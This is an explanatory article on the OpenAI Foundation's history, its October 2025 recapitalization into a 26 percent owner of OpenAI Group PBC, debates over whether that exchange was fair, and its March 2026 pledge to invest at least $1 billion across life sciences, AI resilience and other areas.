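# The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge and OpenAI's nonprofit mission after the 2025 recapitalization

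## How did a nonprofit come to own a quarter of OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation is an American nonprofit that controls and partly owns OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a research laboratory called OpenAI, Inc. It took its present name on 28 October 2025, when it exchanged its claim on the company's profits for about 26 percent of the company's shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The Foundation and the company share the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

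The name OpenAI covers two organizations, a nonprofit and a for-profit company that has existed since 2019. The 2025 deal changed the company's legal form to a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit as its controlling owner. Descriptions of the deal conflict because they use the name for different organizations. News reports often say that OpenAI became a for-profit. As late as December 2026, The New York Times wrote that OpenAI had "transformed its structure to become a for-profit entity", a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). On the day of the deal, Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, said that OpenAI "remains a non-profit" in the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025).

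### A laboratory without owners

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and later attached it to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity registry. Under the certificate, OpenAI existed "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes". A nonprofit's charitable purpose is legally binding, so directors must use the organization's money and property for that purpose and may not give any surplus to themselves or their backers. OpenAI's founders irrevocably dedicated its property to its charitable purpose, and if the organization dissolved, whatever remained had to go to another charity or to government. They also ruled out capital stock, so nobody could own shares in OpenAI.

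OpenAI's purpose, as first written, was to fund research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence, and to open-source that technology where applicable. It did not mention AGI. OpenAI says it rephrased its mission in 2019. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against the restructuring, quotes the newer wording as the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles.

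OpenAI launched publicly three days after the filing. Its announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (2015), presented nonprofit status as a way to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The backers, who included co-chairs Sam Altman and Elon Musk as well as Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, together committed $1 billion. By OpenAI's later count, the nonprofit raised only $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

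### The for-profit arm of 2019

That position lasted about three years. OpenAI's leaders concluded that the best AI systems would need ever more computing power, and in 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take on the order of $10 billion. Donors were not going to give that much, and OpenAI, as a corporation without stock, had no shares to sell to investors. In March 2019, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced a for-profit arm controlled by the nonprofit's board, with an unusual rule about who would get the profits.

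Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a ceiling that each of them negotiated in advance. For first-round investors, the ceiling was 100 times their investment, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower ceilings in later rounds. Any returns above the ceilings belonged to the nonprofit.

From 2019, the nonprofit controlled the company and had a claim on any profit left after investors and staff had received their capped returns. The claim would pay nothing if the company did only moderately well, but it could pay enormously if AGI arrived and proved as lucrative as the founders hoped. OpenAI wrote at the time that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The nonprofit traded this claim for shares six years later.

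The 2019 arrangement also had rules against conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit arm at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

The for-profit arm quickly raised money, taking in a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The for-profit arm had around 100 employees in early 2019. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and by the end of 2024 ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users.

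In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after some directors questioned his leadership, but it soon reinstated him. The board's membership then changed, and Taylor became chair.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Reports spread during 2024 that OpenAI planned to restructure. Taylor told Fortune (2024) in October that the nonprofit would continue to exist under any new arrangement and would receive "full value for its current stake" in the business. The board published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", so the nonprofit would no longer have final control. The nonprofit would remain as a wealthy shareholder, receiving shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable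 work in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise capital. Big companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and investors on that scale wanted "conventional equity", meaning shares that give their holders a percentage of whatever the company turns out to be worth, with no cap. Investors in the last two funding rounds could also demand their money back, $26.6 billion plus interest, if OpenAI failed to end nonprofit control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

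A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty than usual. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty is fairly loose, since directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue, even when the named benefit is meant for them. Unlike a charity, a PBC has shareholders and can make them rich. OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and xAI had already chosen this form.

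The term "public benefit corporation" can be confusing because it refers to a type of business in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, but to a type of nonprofit under the charity law of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

### Two attorneys general and a reversal

OpenAI's board could not settle the matter alone. A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give up its property for too little or stray from its purpose, so state attorneys general fill that role. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, as the California Attorney General (2025) set out in an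 agreement with OpenAI.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the planned conversion. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was conducting his own investigation.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that its board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after all. Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, and Jennings's office later described it as the result of "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC.

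In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would also remove the ceilings on returns and that everyone would hold ordinary stock. He said capped profits had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". Unlike the December plan, the new plan left the nonprofit in control of the company. But the nonprofit would give up its claim under the 2019 arrangement to all profits above the ceilings, in exchange for a fixed fraction of the whole company.

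Nobody outside OpenAI knew how large a fraction of the company the nonprofit would own. Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general that the new proposal might be a step in the right direction but that OpenAI had made few details public. The first figure came on 11 September, when Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, put the planned stake at more than $100 billion. By then OpenAI also had a non-binding agreement with Microsoft, whose large claim on profits had complicated the talks. Another investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, had promised $30 billion but could have cut that to $20 billion if the restructuring failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

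### The closing on 28 October 2025

In an agreement dated 27 October, Bonta's office promised not to object to the deal. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Both had obtained commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. On the day of Jennings's statement, Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the recapitalization was complete, after nearly a year of talks with the two offices. Jennings's investigation had lasted just over a year, and Bonta told Fortune that his had taken a year and a half. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk, who had left the board in 2018 and was suing OpenAI, cited the restructuring as evidence that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had deceived him.

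A recapitalization changes the kinds of claim that people hold on a company. OpenAI's replaced the old capped interests with ordinary shares, which all rise and fall in value together. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the shares, along with a right to more if the company's value reaches a set milestone. Critics dispute whether this exchange was fair. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special rights, which it alone holds, to appoint every director and replace them at any time. Its 26 percent would not win a shareholder vote by itself.

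Despite its new name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity under American tax law, not a private foundation. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* distinguishes the two mainly by their level of public involvement. Public charities generally get more of their support from the general public or government. A family or small group typically controls a private foundation, and its money comes from a few sources and from investments. Because private foundations face less public scrutiny, the law restricts them more tightly. They must pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year and may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock, a limit explained in the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*.

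Private foundations must generally pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, which on $130 billion would be $6.5 billion. The rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* how the foundation continues to qualify as a public charity, disagreeing with some commentators who speculated that the recapitalization had turned it into a private foundation.

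In its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the Foundation bases its public charity status on a test of public support. A charity passes if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, and OpenAI reported 86.75 percent. That percentage represents only about $7.7 million in contributions out of $8.9 million in total support from 2020 to 2024, before the recapitalization. At the end of 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and reported net assets of $14 million, and ten months later it held shares worth more than 9,000 times that amount.

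OpenAI's *Our structure* shows how ownership of the company was divided at closing. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation. Capital Brief reported that Microsoft's share would have been 32.5 percent without dilution from recent funding rounds. The percentages below exclude the Foundation's right to additional shares. The value in the last row is calculated from a total company value of roughly $500 billion, which the other two figures imply.

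| Owner of OpenAI Group, 28 October 2025 | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

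## What does the Foundation own, and was it a fair exchange?

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is a 26 percent stake in one private company, OpenAI Group. The shares do not trade on an exchange, so their value is based on the price investors last agreed to pay in a private deal. At the October 2025 price, the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the Foundation's stake about $130 billion.

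On 31 December 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in share rights, or $167 billion in all, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The figures come from the Foundation's 2025 tax filing, the first to cover the deal, which The New York Times obtained and reported on in early December 2026. If the Foundation's stake was still 26 percent, the equity figure implies that OpenAI was worth about $539 billion, 8 percent more than at the closing two months earlier. The $167 billion total makes the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

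The $167 billion does not include free support from OpenAI Group, which is harder to price. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the research, models, services and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### How the share rights pay

The share rights are a warrant, a contract that lets its holder obtain shares later at a price fixed in advance. OpenAI describes the terms only in outline. The warrant expires after 15 years, in October 2040 if the period began at the closing. If the share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the Foundation receives shares, and the further the price is above that level, the more it receives.

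For example, using invented numbers, suppose a share cost $100 at the recapitalization, the set price is $1,000, and the warrant covers 10 million shares.

- If a share costs $900 in 2040, the warrant expires worthless, although the Foundation's original shares have risen ninefold.
- If a share costs $1,500, the right to buy one for $1,000 is worth $500. Across 10 million shares the gain is $5 billion, which the company could pay by handing over about 3.3 million shares.
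- If a share costs $3,000, the gain is $20 billion, or about 6.7 million shares.

The example assumes that the company pays the gain in stock, so the Foundation does not need $10 billion in cash to buy the shares. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it fits the statement that a higher price brings more equity.

The warrant's trigger is the share price, although Taylor spoke of "a valuation milestone" when he announced the deal. A company can raise its total value by selling new shares without raising the price of each one. With the number of shares that existed in October 2025, a tenfold rise in the share price would make OpenAI Group worth about $5 trillion. If the company issued more shares, it would have to be worth more than that before the warrant paid anything.

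As OpenAI describes it, the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires. On that reading, if the price rose to twelve times its starting level by 2035 and then fell to eight times that level by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. This bothers investors as well as critics of the deal, because any shares the Foundation receives will reduce everyone else's percentage of the company. The research firm PitchBook noted in *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) that investors cannot model the effect without that number.

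The tax filing allows a rough minimum estimate of how many shares the warrant covers. The Foundation valued the warrant at 19 percent of the value of its equity. A right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share, so if the Foundation used the same share price for both, the warrant must cover at least 19 percent as many shares as the Foundation already owned, or about 5 percent of the company. The real number is probably higher, because a right that pays only after a tenfold rise should be worth much less than a share.

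OpenAI's audited results for 2025 include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability", according to Quartz (2026). That figure combines warrants with other investors' claims, so it can't be used to check the $26.8 billion.

### Dilution and the funding rounds of 2026

When a company sells new shares, each existing owner owns a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Dilution does not make the existing owners poorer if the buyers pay a fair price, because the company now has the buyers' money.

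For example, in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, Amazon invested $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. The company was valued at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it. If OpenAI had 100 shares before the round and the Foundation owned 26 of them, each share would have been worth $7.3 billion, and the $110 billion would have bought about 15 new ones. The Foundation would then have owned 26 of 115 shares, or 22.6 percent, but its shares would still have been worth about $190 billion, the same as just before the sale.

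OpenAI gave a slightly lower figure, writing in *Scaling AI for everyone* that the round had raised the value of the Foundation's stake to "over $180 billion". If the stake was worth close to $180 billion, the Foundation's share had already fallen to about 25 percent before the February investors put in their money.

The round kept growing after February, and OpenAI said in March that it had closed with $122 billion committed, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, according to *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn*. In November the company began raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Reuters reported an initial $11 billion, citing a source, in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). By 12 November the total had reached $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25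 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cites CNBC.

The table shows the Foundation's stake through these rounds. Entries marked "est." are calculated from the published valuations, assuming that the Foundation sold no shares and the company issued none outside these rounds. Any new stock issued to employees or for acquisitions would lower the later percentages and values.

| Date | Value of OpenAI Group | Foundation's share | Value of the stake |
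|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (closing) | about $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| December 2025 (tax filing) | $539 billion (est.) | 26% (est.) | $140.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $840 billion | 21–23% (est.) | over $180 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 21–22% (est.) | $180–190 billion (est.) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21–22% (est.) | $260–280 billion (est.) |

The Foundation's percentage fell by about a sixth in a year, but the value of its shares roughly doubled because the share price did. This calculation assumes that the number of shares it owns stays the same. The warrant requires the share price to reach ten times its level at the start of that year, which would make the stake worth $1.3 trillion. For the stake to be worth that much at the Foundation's current percentage, OpenAI Group would have to be worth about $6 trillion, nearly five times its value in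 November 2026.

These valuations come from private deals with a few large investors. A public share sale would replace them with a market price. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed for one, which it said "gives us the option to go public sooner" (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). Altman later said no offering would take place in 2026. By September, OpenAI was in early talks about a private round instead, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Companies usually issue new shares when they go public, so a listing would probably dilute the Foundation's stake again.

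### What the nonprofit gave up

Before October 2025, the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps on investors' and employees' returns. It also had an ordinary interest, about 2 percent of the company according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

The value of the old claim depends on how much investors and staff could collect before they hit their caps. OpenAI has not published the total. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, once estimated it at about $272 billion, and critics of the deal have since used that figure. The next table uses his estimate to compare the nonprofit's share under the old claim with its share under a 26 percent stake, for different amounts of profit over the company's lifetime. It ignores the old 2 percent interest, the warrant and later dilution.

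| Total profits paid out | Old claim (everything above $272 billion) | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI earns about $368 billion. Below that, the nonprofit does better with shares, which entitle it to part of every dollar, but above it the old claim would have paid more, by a margin that grows quickly. The recapitalization therefore protected the nonprofit against a mediocre result but cost it most of the proceeds of a spectacular one, which was the reason for having caps.

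The nonprofit also gave up part of its control. It used to have authority over the management of the whole business. Now it appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security decisions, but the company's board makes the other decisions. Not For Private Gain, a group that includes a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, says the nonprofit could previously have decided to keep AGI off the market. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The group found no right to withhold AGI in the new structure, beyond the nonprofit's safety powers and its power over directors.

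Control is also worth money, since buyers generally pay extra for it. A fair price for the exchange would have to cover both the lost profits and whatever authority the nonprofit gave up.

### The case that 26 percent was too little

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most aggressive case against the price in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. Mowshowitz reads this promise as describing something the nonprofit already owned, so he thinks any deal had to pay for it in full.

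He next argues that the caps were low relative to the profits people now expected. He compares Levine's $272 billion with the $1 trillion valuation at which OpenAI reportedly hoped to go public.

Mowshowitz's argument depends mostly on his view of OpenAI as a bet on an extreme outcome. He argues that most of the money it might ever make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that in those futures nearly every additional dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. He quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI to reach a company value of $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent under the caps. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly" as a basis for valuing the company, but he thinks it points in the right direction.

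A simpler calculation shows why the extreme outcomes matter so much. A valuation of $500 billion is an average over many possible futures. If OpenAI has a one-in-ten chance of making $5 trillion and otherwise makes nothing, the average is $500 billion. With investors' returns capped at a total of $272 billion, the nonprofit would receive $4.73 trillion in the good future. Its claim would be worth a tenth of that, or $473 billion, which is 95 percent of the company. If OpenAI is instead certain to make exactly $500 billion, the nonprofit would get $228 billion, or 46 percent. Its claim is worth at least that much under any mix of futures with the same average, because investors can never take more than $272 billion.

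If Levine's estimate was right, 26 percent was too little under any view of OpenAI's prospects. Even in the least favorable case, the old claim was worth $98 billion more than the stake. The warrant, valued at $26.8 billion at year-end, would cover only about a quarter of that difference.

The estimate may well be too low. Mowshowitz himself thinks it already was when Levine made it, and OpenAI has since raised money from more investors, whose claims would have to be added. If the caps came to $370 billion, the guaranteed minimum would fall to $130 billion, which is what the Foundation's shares were worth at the closing. If the caps were higher still, whether the exchange was fair would depend on how likely the enormous profits are, which nobody can measure.

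Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a plausible case exists for over $500 billion. The higher figure is impossible at the October valuation, because the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the Foundation kept $130 billion of it, leaving at most $370 billion to lose. It could hold only if OpenAI was worth far more than investors were paying. Mowshowitz had first believed that the $500 billion valuation excluded the nonprofit's claim, and later corrected this in his post. The lower figure is possible, but it implies that the nonprofit had been entitled to about three quarters of the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his earlier, more modest argument that a sale at fair market value would leave the nonprofit with over 50 percent.

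Mowshowitz also rejects the explanation that OpenAI had to lift the caps to raise money. He grants that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but argues that this was no reason to remove the caps on earlier investments. He also dismisses the risk that investors would ask for refunds, because people who bought in when the company was worth less than $200 billion would hardly want their original money back when it was worth $500 billion.

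In a more careful statement from November 2025, Not For Private Gain compares the outcome with OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would reportedly have received a stake of about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company depending on the valuation used. The final 26 percent was clearly better. But the group also measures the deal against the old claim, and says it would be pleased only if the shares and the warrant together came close to what that claim was worth on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. Otherwise, it writes, the deal is "a loss for the public". The group did not give its own number because OpenAI had not disclosed the caps or the warrant's economics.

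The group also worries that the warrant, whose payment depends on a tenfold rise within a fixed period, gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed when it also decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A larger stake with no deadline would have created less of this pressure, although any shareholder gains when the company grows.

In February 2025 an investor group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which provides an outside benchmark for their value. OpenAI's board rejected the offer. The bid was more than three times the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly considering for the nonprofit a month earlier. It equaled 62 percent of the company's value at $157 billion and 29 percent at $340 billion, the two valuations that Not For Private Gain uses for early 2025. The Foundation eventually received shares worth more than the bid, but the company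 had also become much more valuable by then.

That range supports the critics only weakly. Musk was bidding for control as well as a claim on profits, and the Foundation kept much of its control in October. He was also a competitor who was suing OpenAI, so his offer may not reflect what an ordinary investor would have paid.

### The replies from OpenAI and the regulators

OpenAI's main reply concerns timing. The shares have value now, while the old claim paid nothing until investors had collected everything due to them, which might have taken decades or never happened. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit had gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Getting resources earlier is an advantage for an organization that wants to pay for medical research or for protection against AI risks while those risks are developing. But it doesn't show that the nonprofit received enough shares,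 since the nonprofit could have made the same kind of exchange and asked for more.

Altman said the caps were removed because the world would have many great AGI companies, and this reason bears more directly on the price. Strong competitors would make OpenAI less likely to earn the trillions that made the old claim so valuable and on which Mowshowitz's argument depends. But investors valued the company at $500 billion in October 2025 and at $1.25 trillion a year later, so they evidently did not expect competition to limit its profits to a few hundred billion.

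The company also argued that it could not raise enough capital under the old structure. If so, the nonprofit had to choose between a large share of a company short of money and a smaller share of one that could keep up with its rivals. The 2026 funding rounds are consistent with this, since OpenAI raised well over $100 billion within months of the deal. But they do not show that the nonprofit had to accept 26 percent. If it had received more shares, new investors could have paid less per share, as long as everyone held ordinary stock.

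The earlier investors gave something in return for their uncapped shares, contrary to Mowshowitz's claim. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI in turn agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. It is hard to say how much Microsoft's concessions were worth to the nonprofit, because they benefited the company directly and the Foundation only through its shares.

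OpenAI defends the size of the 26 percent stake by saying that the Foundation also received a warrant, which leaves it "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Microsoft held slightly more shares at the closing, so this claim depends on the warrant paying out or Microsoft's stake shrinking faster than the Foundation's. OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. The advice is better evidence than the vote that the exchange was fair, because all but one of the Foundation's directors were also going to sit on the company's board.

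OpenAI had already defended the restructuring in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, in answer to a petition against it. OpenAI (2025) said that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations and rejected the petition's claim that it had breached a charitable trust.

Delaware made the price part of its review. According to Delaware News (2025), one of Jennings's three aims was fair treatment of the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her financial adviser, Moelis, analyzed the transaction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Moelis analysts also joined the talks with OpenAI, alongside Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, and lawyers from the firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. Delaware's review is the strongest evidence in the deal's favor, because Jennings's advisers worked for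 the state and her office could ask OpenAI for the caps and the terms of the warrant, which outside critics had to guess.

California's position is weaker evidence about the price. In its agreement with OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta's office said it was acting "in reliance on" the company's statements when it promised not to object, including a statement that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement contains no estimate of what the old claim was worth and no terms for the warrant. The promise also depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and the office reserved all rights, so it could return to the question if OpenAI's information turned out to be wrong.

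## What did the Foundation promise in March 2026, and how did Bret Taylor explain its role?

Five months after the recapitalization, the Foundation's only large promise was to spend $25 billion, with no deadline, and it had announced $40.5 million in grants to community groups. On 24 March, Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that over the next year "the Foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion" in four areas: life sciences, AI resilience, community programs, and the effects of AI on jobs and the economy.

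The $1 billion pledge was far more than the nonprofit had ever spent. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up the for-profit arm, and it gave out $7.6 million in 2024, according to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. The pledge is about 130 times the 2024 grants and just over half a percent of the Foundation's OpenAI stake, which the company had valued at more than $180 billion a month earlier.

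### What the wording binds the Foundation to

Taylor's sentence about the $1 billion is a forecast, so if the Foundation invests only $700 million, it will have missed its own estimate but broken no contract. Taylor named no recipients, so no charity could claim a share, and he promised no accounting beyond updates "in the months ahead". He used the word "commitment" only for the $25 billion, which has no deadline, and presented the $1 billion as an expectation with a deadline. The Foundation would mostly risk its reputation by falling short, because its chair published the figure under his own name.

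"Invest" is also a vague word for a charity to use, since it can cover grants, programs run by a foundation's own staff, and loans to or shares in businesses that serve a charitable purpose. The Foundation narrowed the meaning a little on the day of the announcement by saying that the money would go out through external grants and programs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). Programs could still include work that the Foundation does itself.

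Taylor also did not explain whether grants count toward the pledge when the Foundation approves them or when it pays them. If the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first year and paid them in equal annual installments over five years, it would meet the pledge if approvals count, but reach only $200 million if payments count. The wording allows either reading, although most people would probably take "invest over the next year" to mean that the Foundation pays out the money within the year.

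News reports made the promise sound firmer and, in some cases, changed its dates. Beaty wrote that the Foundation had "pledged Tuesday to grant out $1 billion over the next year", but the Foundation had said it expected to invest the money. Fortune's headline tied the whole sum to jobs lost to AI, which was only one of the four areas and the one where the Foundation had the least to announce. Bloomberg Law and The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* both gave the period as 2026. A year from Taylor's note ends on 24 March 2027, so a calendar-year deadline would give the Foundation about twelve weeks less.

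The money comes from the Foundation's own assets, not the company's charitable budget, although Bloomberg Law also wrote that OpenAI would invest it "through its nonprofit arm".

The Foundation later called the $1 billion a "goal" in *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, a recruitment post of 20 August 2026. It wrote that "we are well on our way" but gave no running total. The word "goal" suggests slightly more effort than the earlier "expects", but no more certainty.

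The list of areas also changed. The August post described the money as going to "areas including" AI resilience, life sciences, and a program called AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. It left out jobs and economic impact, and the civil society program replaced community programs. "Including" means the list is not complete, so the Foundation had not necessarily dropped anything. But the change makes the pledge easier to meet, because spending outside the original four areas can now count toward the total.

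### How the pledge relates to the $25 billion commitment

The $25 billion commitment dates from the day of the recapitalization. Taylor wrote then that the Foundation would "initially focus" on two areas. The first was health and curing diseases, starting with open health datasets and funding for scientists. The second was "technical solutions to AI resilience". He argued that society would need a protective layer for AI, much as power grids, hospitals, banks and governments needed cybersecurity once they were online.

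The $1 billion pledge overlaps with the $25 billion commitment, so the two don't add up to $26 billion. According to the March note, the pledge includes "early investments" toward the commitment, so money spent on life sciences or AI resilience counts toward both. Money for jobs or community programs, which the commitment doesn't cover, counts only toward the $1 billion.

Taylor gave no split between the four areas, so nobody outside the Foundation can say how large the overlap is. If $600 million went to life sciences and resilience, for example, the Foundation would have spent 2.4 percent of the $25 billion after a year. Even if the full $1 billion went to those two areas, that would be only 4 percent, and at that pace the Foundation would not finish until 2051. Taylor said the Foundation would "quickly ramp up" in the first year, so he presumably expects it to spend faster later, but he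 has not said how much faster.

The scope of the commitment also changed between October and March. In October, the resilience money was for "practical technical solutions". By March, the program also included new industry standards and research on how AI affects children's development, neither of which is technical in the way the comparison with cybersecurity implied. The health program became Life Sciences and Curing Diseases, a change Taylor attributed to a focus on biology and medical research. The wider scope lets the Foundation respond to harms that people already worry about, but makes it harder to tell whether a given grant is part of the $25 billion.

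### The plans for each area

The Foundation's plans in March ranged from specific research aims to a statement that it was talking to people.

| Area | Part of the $25 billion? | Work named in March | Head named in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Yes | Alzheimer's disease; public health data; high-mortality and high-burden diseases | Jacob Trefethen |
| AI resilience | Yes | Children and youth; biosecurity; model safety | Wojciech Zaremba |
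| Jobs and economic impact | No | None | None |
| Community programs | No | People-First AI Fund | None |

**Life sciences.** The Alzheimer's plan was the most detailed in the note. Taylor said the Foundation would work with research institutions to map disease pathways, the chains of biological events through which the illness develops. They would also look for biomarkers, measurable signs such as a protein in the blood that can help doctors detect a disease or check whether a treatment is working. A third aim was to match treatments to individual patients, including by reusing drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already approved. These drugs have passed safety tests for their original use, so researchers can often start testing them against another disease sooner than they could a new compound.

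The public data plan continued what Taylor had described in October. AI systems learn from data, and much medical data is in closed collections that outside researchers cannot use. The Foundation said it would help partners build open datasets and, "where appropriate", open up closed ones. Taylor said closed datasets should be opened responsibly, but he did not say which ones he had in mind or how the Foundation would protect patients' privacy.

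Taylor did not name any specific high-mortality or high-burden diseases, meaning those that kill or disable many people. The first step was a workshop where AI researchers and disease specialists would look for promising projects. The stated criterion was that the area should lack funding, which is reasonable but leaves a very long list of candidates.

The Foundation's plan for **AI resilience** included biosecurity, meaning preparation for outbreaks, whether natural or caused by someone using AI. The Foundation wanted to improve how outbreaks are detected, prevented and mitigated. It would also fund research into how AI tools affect young people and which safeguards protect them. Beaty noted that the plan came amid lawsuits over claims that AI chatbots had made mental health crises worse.

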